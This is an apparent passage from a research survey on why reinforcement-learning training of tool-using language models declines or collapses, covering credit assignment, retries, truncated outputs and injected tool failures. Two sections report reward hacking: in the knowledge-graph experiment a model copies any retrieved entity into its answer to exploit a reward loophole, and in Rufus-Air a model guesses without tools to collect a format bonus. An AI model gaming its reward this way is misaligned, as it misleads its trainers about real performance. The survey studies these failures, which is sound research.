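In the main run, wrong trajectories had more tool tokens per turn than correct ones in 468 of the 500 batches. The average difference grew from 24 tokens in the first 200 steps to 122 afterwards. The researchers also trained the model on other mathematics datasets and found the same imbalance at step 300, even on one where it answered 78 percent of the training problems correctly.

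The sign of the imbalance alone doesn't predict a decline, though, because it was already unfavourable in 173 of the first 200 batches, before accuracy peaked. The size of the imbalance may matter more, or something else may have caused both the decline and the growth in the imbalance.

Negative credit also does not explain why the model kept calling the interpreter. One possible reason is that most of the penalised tokens are code, and only a few belong to the marker that opens a call. The penalty could then make the model's usual code less likely without making the model much less likely to start a call. The prompt for the mathematics experiments also instructs the model to use Python at least once before answering.

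### Why long trajectories count for more

Many implementations average the training loss over all the tokens in a batch. Each trajectory's influence is then proportional to its length, and retries make trajectories longer.

To see the effect, suppose that each correct trajectory in the example has 250 tokens and the wrong one has 1,600. The wrong trajectory is one of four but supplies 68 percent of the tokens. Tool calls make up 40 percent of each correct trajectory and 25 percent of the wrong one. If all four trajectories had equal weight, tool credit would be positive:

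$$\frac{3 \times 0.40 \times 0.91 - 0.25 \times 1.10}{4} \approx +0.21$$

Averaged over tokens, it is −164/2,350, or about −0.07. The trajectories and advantages are the same in both calculations, and only the weighting has changed. In general, the shift is

$$C_{\text{token}} - C_{\text{trajectory}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(L, c)}{\text{mean}(L)}$$

where *L* is a trajectory's length and *c* its tool credit per token. Averaging over tokens lowers the total whenever longer trajectories tend to carry lower credit.

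The researchers calculated tool credit with equal weights and with length weighting for all 500 batches of the main run. Credit was negative in 8.2 percent of batches with equal weights and in 80.8 percent with length weighting. Length weighting changed credit from positive to negative in 368 batches (73.6 percent) and from negative to positive in only five.

They made this comparison on batches from a single run and didn't train a second model with equal weights, so we don't know whether that would have prevented the decline. They did train a smaller model with Dr. GRPO, a variant that divides by a constant instead of the response length and leaves out the standard deviation. This model averaged 29.0 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.6 percent for multi-turn GRPO. But Dr. GRPO also gives every token equal weight, so long trajectories keep their extra influence.

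### Retries, timeouts and wrong answers

At step 500, the trained model made another call in the next turn in 89.4 percent of trajectories whose first execution failed, compared with 11.9 percent of those whose first execution succeeded. It wrote a median of 2,048 more tokens after a failure and 107 after a success. Most of the paper's other experiments limit each turn to 2,048 tokens, so many of the continuations after a failure may have been cut off at that limit.

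Retries were also more common in trajectories that ended in a wrong answer. The last two rows of the table cover programming problems and a simulated shopping site.

| Model and task | Retry rate, wrong answers | Retry rate, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 31.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 60.6% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 36.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 88.7% | 50.9% |
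| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming | 77.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shopping | 85.3% | 78.1% |

As with long search trajectories, hard problems probably explain part of this difference. Retry rates are also high for correct answers, so some retries probably led to a correct answer after a failed call. Penalizing retries may therefore discourage useful behavior.

In these data, failures include both timeouts and ordinary errors. The main experiments use a fixed limit of three seconds, so they don't show how many failures a longer limit would prevent. A timeout can happen because the model wrote a slow program or because a busy sandbox ran a good program slowly, and the trajectory gets the same reward either way.

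*PRUNETIR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the link between failed calls and wrong answers in a model that had finished training. They gave Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter and problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Attempts with wrong answers averaged 14.6 failed calls, compared with 2.0 for correct attempts. The medians are closer, at 4 and 1, so a few very long attempts account for much of the difference. In at least half of the wrong attempts, every call failed. When the model fixed an error, it usually needed only a few turns.

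The PruneTIR method uses this pattern to limit retries. Once the model fixes an error, PruneTIR deletes the failed attempts from the model's context. If an error remains after two more turns, PruneTIR deletes those attempts and has the model write a new call in their place. After two such restarts in a row, the model has to reason without the tool for a while. Accuracy rose from 62.1 to 72.7 percent, and tool calls per problem fell from 7.7 to 4.2.

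The problems were the same with and without PruneTIR, so difficulty can't explain the gain. Accumulated failed calls evidently do some harm, which lowers *b* in the break-even formula. Deleting them may help by giving the model a cleaner context, but PruneTIR also saves context space and gives the model new attempts. Fewer calls can't fully explain the gain, because with Qwen3-14B on the 2025 competition, accuracy rose from 60.4 to 66.4 percent while calls rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4.

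### Three corrections to the training signal

The remedy in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* is Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), which adds three components to multi-turn GRPO.

If the average advantage over all the tool tokens in a group is negative, Advantage Projection adds the same amount to each tool token's advantage to bring the average to zero. In the worked example, the average is −164/700, or about −0.23. Adding 0.23 moves the calls in the correct trajectories from +0.91 to +1.15 and those in the wrong trajectory from −1.10 to −0.86. This removes the overall penalty on calling while still favouring the calls from correct trajectories.

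That penalty is sometimes deserved, as it is when a tool returns only junk, and Advantage Projection then removes part of the signal to stop calling. Decision Contrast can put some of it back. It compares the average reward of trajectories that call a tool with that of trajectories that answer directly, for the same problem:

$$U = \frac{n}{n+\eta}\,(\bar{R}_{\text{call}} - \bar{R}_{\text{direct}})$$

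Here *n* is the size of the smaller set, and the setting η shrinks the result when that set is small. TACA adds a multiple of *U* to the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from the advantage of those that open a direct answer. In the earlier group of eight trajectories, one of the four that called the tool was correct, as were two of the four that answered directly. With η = 1, *U* would be 4/5 × (0.25 − 0.5), or −0.2, which discourages calling. If all eight trajectories call the tool, or none does, *U* is zero, so Decision Contrast can't restore tool calls once the model has completely stopped making them.

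Supervised Replay might help keep a model from abandoning tool calls. It saves the tool-calling turns from trajectories that end in a correct answer. At each update, it trains the model to reproduce the calls from up to 32 of these turns in their original context. The saved turns remain available for a while, even if the current model makes few calls. Because Supervised Replay filters only by the final answer, it can also save calls that crashed before the model recovered.

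The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks. ReTool and SimpleTIR are other methods for training models to use a code interpreter.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no tool | 20.96 | 31.56 |
| No training, prompted to use Python | 5.51 | 20.17 |
| GRPO without a tool | 28.33 | 36.37 |
| ReTool | 28.59 | 36.76 |
| SimpleTIR | 27.47 | 39.67 |
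| Multi-turn GRPO | 28.63 | 39.90 |
| TACA | 33.24 | 43.51 |

TACA gains 4.61 and 3.61 points over multi-turn GRPO. It also gains 3.38 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.56 with Llama-3.2-1B. Each result comes from one training seed, but the gain appears in all four models.

In the 1.5B version, removing Advantage Projection lowers the score by 2.97 points, removing Decision Contrast by 2.66 and removing Supervised Replay by 3.03. These losses add up to nearly twice the total gain, so the components evidently depend on each other. With only two of them, the model scores just 1.6 to 2.0 points higher than multi-turn GRPO.

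On programming problems, the average score rose from 42.0 to 53.7. More than half of that rise comes from one of the four problem sources. The score there went from exactly 25 to exactly 50, which suggests that the source has few problems. On the shopping site, the success rate rose from 56.8 to 67.2 percent.

These results support TACA as a way to improve accuracy, but they don't directly show that it prevents the decline in the main run. That decline happened under multi-turn GRPO on the 3B model after step 200, while the paper plots TACA's training behaviour against ReTool's for 100 steps on the 1.5B model.

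### A baseline that nearly stopped calling

ReTool's behavior in that comparison is much closer to learned avoidance. Over the 100 steps, only 1.5 percent of ReTool's trajectories contained a tool call, compared with 75.8 percent of TACA's, and the paper describes ReTool as increasingly answering without tools. Training accuracy was about the same, at 49.2 and 48.1 percent, so the difference would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

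Based on the published shares, about 28 percent of ReTool's trajectories with a tool call were correct, compared with 49 percent of those without. Under TACA, the figures were 55 percent with a call and 25 percent without. ReTool's few calls probably came mostly from early in training, when its answers were worse with or without a call, so the gap may overstate how much calling reduced accuracy.

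The interpreter seems to have worked, but the model used it poorly. Prompting the untrained 1.5B model to use Python cut its accuracy from 21.0 to 5.5 percent. The model may therefore have fallen into the learning trap that *Pixel Reasoner* describes.

### Collapse without a faulty tool

A model can also lose its ability to use a tool when the tool works properly. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and a working E5 search engine, and the reward collapsed within 300 steps in every case. They attribute this to Lazy Likelihood Displacement, in which correct trajectories become no more likely, or even less likely, although each update should favour them. According to the abstract of the paper's ICML 2026 version, incorrect trajectories lose likelihood in the same way. If both kinds lose probability,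 other text must gain it, which fits the nonsense that the model began to write.

In one example, the question is who won Australia's 2015 National Rugby League grand final. Two trajectories make nearly the same search and retrieve the same articles. One ends with the answer "North Queensland Cowboys" and earns a reward of 1, while the other ends with "North Queensland" and earns 0. The penalty for the shortened name also applies to the search, which worked. Because the two trajectories are so similar, making the wrong one less likely also makes the correct one less likely.

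Deng and colleagues derive a measure of this interference for an action in a correct trajectory, such as a search query. In simplified form, it is

$$G = w_- \sum_{\text{wrong}} \alpha\,\langle h, h_- \rangle \; - \; w_+ \sum_{\text{correct}} \alpha\,\langle h, h_+ \rangle$$

The *h* terms are the model's internal representations of the text at each token, and their inner product is large when the model represents two contexts similarly. Each α measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at two tokens, and the *w* terms weight the wrong and correct trajectories. As *G* grows, the action gains less probability from the update, or may even lose some. Wrong trajectories reduce the gain most when they resemble correct ones and when the model assigns them low probability, because unlikely text produces large prediction errors.

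To measure the effect, the researchers took checkpoints of the 3B model and applied a single GRPO update for one question at a time, restoring the checkpoint after each. By steps 120 to 140, the update made correct trajectories less likely on more than half of the questions. At about the same point, in roughly 60 percent of wrong trajectories, the first search returned the same documents as a search in a correct trajectory. The number of valid searches stayed nearly constant until the collapse, so anyone monitoring tool calls would have had little warning.

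Their remedy adds a penalty when an update makes an action from a trajectory with a non-negative advantage less likely. With a weak penalty, training collapsed about 20 steps later than without one, and with a stronger penalty it didn't collapse within the 500 steps they plot. The average EM of the 7B base model rose from 0.350 to 0.480, although the lower figure comes from *Search-R1*, which used a slightly different set-up. Llama-3.2-3B never learned to use the search engine with plain GRPO and averaged 0.212, but with the penalty it learned to search and reached 0.374.

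This account concerns GRPO, so it doesn't directly explain why PPO runs collapsed in the experiments with empty search results. SimpleTIR starts from a related observation. According to *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, SimpleTIR's developers connect very unlikely text to sudden jumps in the size of the updates, and they discard trajectories containing a turn with neither complete code nor an answer. A complete program that crashes would pass this filter, so SimpleTIR doesn't remove the penalty on ordinary retries.

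The format collapse that Hao and colleagues describe doesn't require a faulty tool either. They traced it to overly probable control tokens, including the marker that opens a tool call. They tested the collapsed model on a separate set of tool-use tasks in two call formats. In the format from training, it scored 0, while the untrained model scored 31.6. In a different format, it scored 24.75, close to the untrained model's 26.0, which is their evidence that the underlying ability survived. Both models scored 0 on the multi-turn tasks in the second format, so the result shows only that the collapsed model could still make simpler calls.

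### How to tell the explanations apart

These three explanations may apply to different runs. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, the model's accuracy declined over 300 steps but stayed well above zero, whereas the models of Deng and colleagues and of Hao and colleagues collapsed completely. When any of the three explanations could account for a decline, they lead to different predictions.

| Test | Negative tool credit | Lazy Likelihood Displacement | Control-token spikes |
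|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct trajectories saved earlier | Falls mainly in the tool calls | Falls in the reasoning and the calls | Changes most around the control tokens |
| Probability of opening a call | Falls or stays level | Falls in contexts where a call is right | Rises, even where no call belongs |
| Accuracy in a new call format | Probably still poor | Probably still poor | Largely recovers |
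| Training with fewer execution failures | Smaller or later decline | Less direct effect | Little effect |

A researcher could run the first two tests by saving correct trajectories early in training and measuring the probability of their call markers, code, reasoning and answers separately at each later checkpoint. The format test requires only the finished model.

The last test requires new training runs. Copies of one model could train with interpreter time limits of 1, 3 and 30 seconds. If retries are reducing tool credit, the longer limits should produce fewer retries and a smaller difference in tool tokens per turn. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure, because a longer limit also lets slow but correct programs finish. If all three copies collapsed at about the same step despite clearly different failure rates, execution failures would be an unlikely cause.

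Swapping the remedies would give less decisive evidence. Advantage Projection changes only the weights on tool calls, so if it prevented a collapse by itself, that would favour the explanation based on tool credit. Deng and colleagues' penalty protects everything in a correct trajectory, including tool calls, so its success would fit more than one explanation. Retries could also contribute to two of the mechanisms at once. They add tool tokens to wrong trajectories, and Deng and colleagues found that each further round of tool output makes the model's next words less likely, which increases the interference between wrong and correct trajectories.

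## Empty and truncated tool outputs

A model can fix a failed call only if it can work out what went wrong. If its program uses an undefined variable, Python's error message includes the line number and ends with something like "NameError: name 'a' is not defined". An empty list from a database gives the model much less information. The model may have asked about the wrong entity or the wrong relation, or the database may not contain the fact.

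Tool outputs can also be so long that they fill the context before the model has answered. The training system can truncate them, but this may remove the evidence the model needs.

### Seven rewards for querying a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a person and their place of birth. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using Freebase, a large knowledge graph, through four deliberately bare commands. Two commands list the relations leading out of or into an entity, and the other two list the entities that a given relation links to it. The model must refer to entities by codes such as "m.0d3k14", and a failed query returns an empty list. The model gets up to five turns of calls per question.

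The researchers first had the model imitate 5,000 correct examples, then trained it using GRPO with seven reward designs. Some runs also differ in their starting point or in how strongly they penalise drift from it, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A grounded answer is correct and contains an entity that a command returned. The figures cover 3,531 test questions.

| What the reward measured | Calls per question | EM | Grounded answers | Outcome |
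|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (two versions) | 0–1 | 0% | 0% | Format collapse |
| Answer, call syntax, relations on the correct path, match between reasoning and calls | 1.0 | 32.5% | 0.03% | Used a single command |
| Answer, variety of commands, non-empty results | 2.3 | 32.2% | 3.0% | Calls unreadable by step 200 (figures from step 100) |
| The same, with a stronger penalty on drift | 3.0 | 38.4% | 3.8% | Stable |
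| Answer, variety of commands, retrieved entities in the answer | 3.0 | 39.5% | 9.6% | Collapsed by step 300 (figures from step 250) |
| Answer, variety of commands, non-empty results, after imitating the model's own successes | 3.0 | 40.0% | 5.8% | Stable |

The answer-only rewards probably failed because they had so little to reinforce. Before reinforcement learning, the model made almost five tool calls per question, but hardly any of its answers matched the reference exactly.

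When trained with the reward that checked syntax and reasoning, the model made one call per question, always to the command that lists an entity's outgoing relations, which is the only command that never returns an empty list. The calls didn't help. When the model had 16 attempts at each of 500 questions, its solve rate was 0.4 percentage points lower with the tool than without it.

The model may have settled on this command because it couldn't fail, which would be a form of avoidance not visible in the call count. But the reward didn't penalise empty results, and the command is also easier to write than the two that list entities, because it needs an entity but no relation. Li and colleagues suspected a similar retreat to easy calls when they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for code that failed to run. Accuracy didn't improve, and they suggest that the penalty encouraged overly simple programs.

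### The rise and collapse of grounded answers

The run that collapsed started from the stable model with the stronger drift penalty. Over 250 steps, the share of grounded answers rose from 3.8 to 9.6 percent while the model kept making three calls per question, so its queries were improving. By step 300, it was making one call per question and giving no grounded answers, and its EM had fallen from 39.5 percent to zero. Sun and Kazakov saw the same rise and collapse with four random seeds.

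They attribute this to the model exploiting a loophole in the reward. A quarter of the reward depended on the share of calls that returned an entity appearing in the answer. If the model makes one call, copies any entity from the result into its answer and stops, that share is 100 percent, even when the answer is wrong. More calls can only maintain or lower the share.

The reward measurements partly support this. Between steps 250 and 300, the answer score dropped from 0.41 to almost zero, yet the total reward peaked at step 300. However, half of the reward depended on using a variety of commands, which should have discouraged the model from making just one call. The loophole also doesn't explain why the other parts of the reward had fallen to about 0.09 by step 400.

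In this run, the model called the tool for every question but used the result to collect reward rather than to find the answer, so its behavior isn't learned avoidance.

### Do informative error messages help?

Sun and Kazakov argue that the knowledge graph is hard to learn because its failures contain little information. In their runs, at least 99 percent of failed calls returned the same empty list, whereas an irrelevant web page can still be read and many web services name the parameter that caused an error. The model also has to copy meaningless codes exactly from one call to the next, and it probably saw little Freebase navigation before training.

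They tested part of this account by replacing the empty lists with messages that distinguished a missing entity from a relation that the entity didn't have. Under the reward with the loophole, both runs still collapsed to zero correct answers and about one call per question by step 150.

Changing the reward worked better. When the retrieval part of the reward required at least two different calls with non-empty results, three runs of 300, 350 and 400 steps did not collapse, and the model kept making three calls per question. This suggests that the loophole caused the collapse and that empty lists weren't necessary for it. However, the messages also gave the model extra text to copy into its answer, which complicates the comparison.

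Under the reward for variety and non-empty results, two runs with messages reached a best EM of 37.0 and 36.5 percent, compared with 34.0 percent without messages. The test had only 200 questions, so the difference is five or six questions and could easily be due to chance.

Better messages, such as ones that suggest the right spelling, might also help less than the errors suggest. Sun and Kazakov examined 818 wrong answers that the most accurate model gave after its searches found nothing relevant. In 70 percent of these, the relation in the first call was within one character of a correct one. But when they replaced the relation in every call with a correct one, EM rose by only 0.20 percentage points. Correcting the entities instead raised it by 0.42 points. The model may need to get the relation and the entity right at once, over several calls.

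Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, came closest to learned avoidance. After it was trained to imitate successful examples, it called a command on 44.4 percent of test questions. That share fell to 0.1 percent after 50 steps of GRPO and to zero after 100, while EM rose from 28.4 to 34.5 percent.

Llama's decline in tool calls is hard to attribute to the empty lists. The recipe Sun and Kazakov followed bases three quarters of the reward on tool use, so a trajectory without calls could earn at most 0.25. Calling should have earned more unless it greatly reduced accuracy or the model often wrote the calls incorrectly. Sun and Kazakov didn't train Llama with informative messages, so we don't know whether such messages would have kept it calling tools. Empty results don't always reduce calls, since one of the models trained with a search engine that returned no results searched more.

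### When the missing part was the evidence

A truncated output can be as uninformative as an empty one. Suppose a coding agent runs a test suite that prints 5,000 lines, with the one failure near the end. If the system keeps only the first 500 lines, the model sees only passed tests. Without a notice that the output was cut, it may reasonably conclude that its code works.

In the break-even formula, losing the evidence lowers *q*, the chance that a call returns something useful. If the model doesn't notice that an output was truncated, *b*, the accuracy after a useless result, may also fall, because the remaining text can be misleading. Both changes make calling the tool less worthwhile.

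A notice that output was truncated gives the model a chance to recover. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 published trajectories from coding agents and found 518 truncated outputs. When the notice included advice, such as searching for a particular term (468 cases), the agent narrowed its request in the next action 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 44.0 percent when the notice gave no advice (50 cases). The agents never repeated the identical command, and only one ended its attempt after a notice with advice.

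These agents weren't being trained. Nobody assigned the two kinds of notice at random, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. Kumar also didn't check whether the narrower requests recovered the missing information. Still, when the agents could see that an output had been cut, they mostly made another call.

### A token budget for long outputs

Keeping the whole output instead of truncating it uses more of the model's fixed-size context. Each output stays there for the rest of the trajectory unless the system removes it. If the context fills up before the model answers, the outcome reward is usually zero, even if the evidence was good.

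Suppose the context holds 32,000 tokens. The prompt takes up 2,000, the final answer needs 600, and the model writes 400 tokens of reasoning and query for each call. The number of calls that fit is

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{32{,}000 - 2{,}000 - 600}{400 + \text{output length}} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose also that the question requires three useful results. The model keeps calling until it has them, and then answers correctly 60 percent of the time. If it runs out of space first, it scores zero. The table shows its average accuracy for two values of *q*.

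| Tokens per output | Calls that fit | Accuracy if *q* = 0.8 | Accuracy if *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 6,000 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

Suppose the model can answer directly with an accuracy of 0.30, using a few hundred tokens of reasoning. Direct answers never reach the limit, and they beat calling the tool in the bottom right cell. That tool is as reliable as the one in the cell above, but its outputs are three times as long. A less reliable tool makes the problem worse because the model needs more calls to collect the same evidence.

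In this example, cutting outputs from 6,000 to 500 tokens raises accuracy from 0.49 to 0.60 even if the lost evidence lowers *q* from 0.8 to 0.4, because the model can make 32 calls instead of 4. But this assumes that another call can find evidence missing from the first. If the system always cuts off the end of a file and the evidence is there, repeating the call won't help.

The model could also learn to stop after two or three calls and guess, so a tight limit can reduce the number of calls without making the model stop using the tool.

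Real outputs vary widely in length. In the trajectories Kumar studied, the median output was between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and software, but the longest was 33,494 tokens, more than the context in the example. Tool outputs accounted for 66 to 74 percent of the transcript's growth. The collection leaves out agents that reached their step limit, so it probably understates how often long outputs cause trouble.

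Search agents that run out of context or steps are usually failing already. *ReSum* (2025) finds that successful trajectories generally fit in the context, while failed ones often exceed 32,000 tokens. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) raised an agent's limit from 50 to 300 steps. At every limit, most failed attempts used all the available steps, while the median length of successful attempts didn't noticeably increase. However, the agent did solve some of the harder questions when given a higher limit, so some attempts had failed only because they ran out of steps.

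Length limits can affect training even without tools. *PAEC* (2026) trained models to reason within 3,072 tokens, and about a tenth of the responses were cut off at the start of training. A response without a final answer can't reliably earn a reward, so the limit may select against long responses, and the model produced fewer over-length ones as training continued. Tool outputs would add to this pressure because they take up tokens the model could otherwise use for reasoning.

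### Training the same agent with half the context

In *LexiHorizon*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to search the web with a context limit of either 64,000 or 128,000 tokens per trajectory. With the smaller limit, trajectories kept running out of context, and tool calls then fell sharply. With the larger one, calls rose gradually and levelled off.

Both agents kept only their five latest tool outputs in full. The system replaced each older output with a short marker but kept the model's reasoning and tool calls. A third agent trained with the larger budget and kept every output. The table includes their scores on XBench, a set of difficult search questions.

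| Training | Valid answers | XBench accuracy | Calls per question in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 51.1% | Not given |
| 64,000 tokens, five latest outputs kept | 67.0% | 22.8% | Not given |
| 128,000 tokens, five latest outputs kept | 99.9% | 59.8% | 54.9 |
| 128,000 tokens, all outputs kept | 96.0% | 49.6% | 29.5 |

The first two trained agents differed only in their budget, so comparing them provides good evidence that a tight budget can reduce tool calls during training. However, there seems to have been only one run with each budget.

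The fall in calls looks more like a general collapse than learned avoidance. A model that had only learned to avoid searching could still answer some questions from memory, but this model's reward fell to nearly zero, its choices lost almost all their variety, and a third of its test trajectories had no valid answer.

The reward may have contributed. A trajectory that ends without an answer gets no accuracy reward and loses 0.1 for the missing answer, plus another 0.2 if its reasoning is unfinished, so it can score worse than a short wrong answer. The reward also includes a bonus for tool calls, worth up to 15 percent of the accuracy reward, but it requires an answer that is at least partly correct, so trajectories that ran out of room before answering couldn't receive it.

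It isn't entirely clear how the limit worked. In testing, the agent with the larger budget ended with an average of 19,303 tokens in its context, and 95 percent of its trajectories ended below about 28,000, so a 64,000-token limit on context would rarely have affected it. The budget may count outputs that the system has already removed, or trajectories may have been much longer earlier in training.

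The agent that kept only recent outputs also made almost twice as many search calls in testing as the one that kept everything, although both had the same bonus for calls. Nong and colleagues suggest that old results interfere with new queries. But the agents' contexts differed in testing as well as in training, so the experiment doesn't separate what they learned in training from how they coped with a crowded context during the test.

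Removing old outputs lost some evidence. Nong and colleagues found 55 trajectories in which a removed output had contained valid evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the model had already noted the evidence in its reasoning. In the other 11, the evidence was lost. All 11 had more than 40 calls, and trajectories that long most need the extra space.

### How training systems shorten outputs

Li and colleagues shorten each error message to one line before passing it to the model. This saves space by removing long, irrelevant file paths, but it also removes the line number. The shortened message can still be enough for the model to fix its code, as when it received "TypeError: 'int' object is not subscriptable", corrected how its program handled the results, and solved the problem. But they don't compare training with full and shortened messages, so we don't know how much losing the line numbers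 affects training.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cuts the results of commands to a fixed number of tokens before the model sees them, so that long build and test logs don't use up its context. It summarises long web pages but keeps names, dates and numbers exactly as written. The training system also records why each trajectory ended, so it can distinguish a finished answer from a full context. Some systems use that information to leave cut-off trajectories out of the update.

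A system can also wait until context space runs short before cutting down tool results. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes summarising earlier tool results once the context passes 80,000 tokens. *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) uses a sliding window during both training and testing, so that the model learns under the conditions it will face later.

In *Rufus-Air*, the search agent has 128,000 tokens and up to 100 calls per trajectory, and it loses 0.1 reward if it reaches either limit without answering. An earlier reward gave a bonus for any answer in the right format, and the model learned to collect it by guessing without tools. Chang and colleagues removed the bonus and now require at least two successful calls for a positive reward.

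Tool calls fell early in the final run even with these rules, then rose again. Chang and colleagues checked individual trajectories and concluded that the model wasn't avoiding its tools. Successful trajectories had shortened by about 4 calls and unsuccessful ones by about 7, while accuracy on separate questions kept rising. Later, the number of trajectories with more than 45 calls grew from 49 to 133, and their success rate rose from 24 to 43 percent.

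## Injecting tool failures during training

Researchers can measure how an unreliable tool affects learning by breaking it on purpose. They train copies of one model with different rates of random tool failure, then test every copy with working tools. The test conditions are identical, so any consistent difference between the copies comes from what they learned.

### A travel planner whose tools fail at random

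*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* reports this experiment on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning requests. The model uses six tools to look up cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation in a local database. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check for common sense, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice, and for the user's demands, such as staying within a budget or avoiding flights.

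The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate 1,198 successful plans by a larger model. They then trained it with GRPO on about 1,000 requests, sampling eight trajectories for each. During GRPO training, every tool call had a fixed chance of returning only an error message that the tool was unavailable. The researchers varied that chance from 0 to 10 percent between runs and kept everything else the same.

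Without injected failures, this recipe raised the success rate from 12.2 to 48.2 percent. Failure rates of up to 5 percent made little difference to the final result. At 10 percent, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and its success rate with working tools and all its other scores fell clearly. There seems to have been only one run at each rate, so the tolerable limit could be somewhat lower or higher than these results suggest.

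The researchers report success rates for these runs but not the number of tool calls. The experiment therefore shows that failures impaired learning, but not that the model avoided its tools.

Avoiding the tools would have been a poor strategy here anyway. One of the checks rejects any plan with details that aren't in the database, so a model can hardly succeed from memory. This puts *p*₀ in the break-even formula close to zero, so even a very unreliable tool is worth calling.

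The wording of the error message may have added to the harm. The failures were random, so an immediate retry would have worked nine times in ten even at the highest failure rate. But the message doesn't indicate that the fault is temporary, and the published system prompt instructs the model to treat tool outputs as "authoritative and complete". A model that follows this instruction has good reason to give up on the tool after seeing the error.

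### How a small failure rate adds up

A failure rate of 10 percent sounds mild, but it applies to every call. If each call fails independently with probability *f*, the chance that a trajectory with *n* calls meets at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

| Failure rate per call | 9 calls | 20 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 37% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 61% | 88% | 99% |

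The plans that the TravelPlanner model imitated averaged 9.2 calls, so the first column is the closest match. The search agent that Nong and colleagues trained with the larger budget made about 55 calls per question, so it would rarely finish a trajectory without a failure even if only 5 percent of calls failed.

The damage depends on what the model does after a failure. If it retries each failed call once, it loses the information only when both attempts fail, which happens 1 percent of the time at a 10 percent failure rate. A single retry therefore moves the model from the bottom row of the table to the top one.

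If any failure instead ruined the plan, the model's initial success rate of 12.2 percent would drop, with nine calls, to 7.7 percent at a failure rate of 5 percent and to 4.7 percent at 10 percent. The chance that a group of eight trajectories contains at least one success would drop from 65 percent to 47 and 32 percent, respectively. This fits the researchers' explanation that frequent failures deprive the model of reward by preventing successful trajectories. The true loss of signal was probably smaller, because their reward also gives partial credit for passing all the checks of one kind.

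When a model can answer some questions from memory, the same arithmetic can favor avoiding tools. Suppose it answers 30 percent of questions correctly without tools and 60 percent after a complete series of successful calls, but always answers incorrectly if a call fails. Using tools then raises its expected accuracy only if more than half of all series finish without a failure. If each call has a 10 percent chance of failing, series of up to six calls meet that threshold, or up to 68 if the model retries each failed call once. A model might therefore learn to avoid a fairly reliable tool because it hasn't learned to retry.

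### Live travel services and a cached copy

In *DeepTravel*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025) dealt with real tool failures rather than injected ones. They trained an AI travel agent for the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, with tools for flights, trains, hotels, routes, places and web search. The live services behind these tools limit how many requests they accept per second, and their answers change with prices and availability.

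The researchers therefore built a sandbox that stores the services' answers. It fetches a live answer for each new query, reuses that answer when the query is repeated, and refreshes its data every 24 hours.

When the agent trained on the live services, the success rate of its tool calls was unstable and consistently lower than in the sandbox, and its reward didn't clearly improve. Reinforcement learning in the sandbox raised the eight-billion-parameter agent's pass rate on easy requests without personal constraints from 41.1 percent, its level after imitation, to 54.3 percent.

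This comparison isolates the effect of failures less well than the TravelPlanner experiment does, because the live services also gave inconsistent answers. Training may have caused some of the failures. One pass over 500 requests made 12,883 tool calls, which could easily exceed the services' limits if many trajectories ran at once. The agent also had at most eight turns per trajectory, so a failed call could use up an eighth of them, whereas the TravelPlanner model could make up to 60 calls.

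The sandbox also makes it useful to repeat failed requests. If all eight trajectories for a request fail, Ning and colleagues save the request and try it again later in training. Because the saved tool answers stay the same between refreshes, a later success is more likely to come from a better policy than from a service that has started working again. The pass rate on hard requests with no personal constraints was 20.2 percent with these repeats and 8.8 percent without them.

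DiDi then connected a larger agent, trained in the same way, to its real service. Over three months, human annotators found 82.6 percent of its itineraries acceptable. An agent evidently doesn't need to train on live failures to work with live tools, although the acceptance rate doesn't measure how well it handles tool failures.

### Teaching recovery by example

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, use supervised learning to teach models to recover from tool failures. They insert a failure into a recorded tool-use session, cut the session off at that point, and have GPT-5 write a continuation that recovers. The model is then trained to imitate more than 50,000 of these examples, with extra weight on the text of the recovery.

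The right recovery depends on the error. The agent should correct a malformed request. After an internal server error, it should retry with increasing delays and stop after three or four attempts. If the service rejects its credentials or denies permission, the agent should stop and report the problem, because retrying won't help.

PALADIN also helps the model during use. When a call fails, PALADIN finds the most similar case in a list of about 55 known failures and supplies the matching recovery. The table gives the percentage of failures from which each model recovered, with and without this help. The second column covers agents trained only on successful sessions.

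| Model | Untrained | Trained on successes only | PALADIN without the list | PALADIN with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

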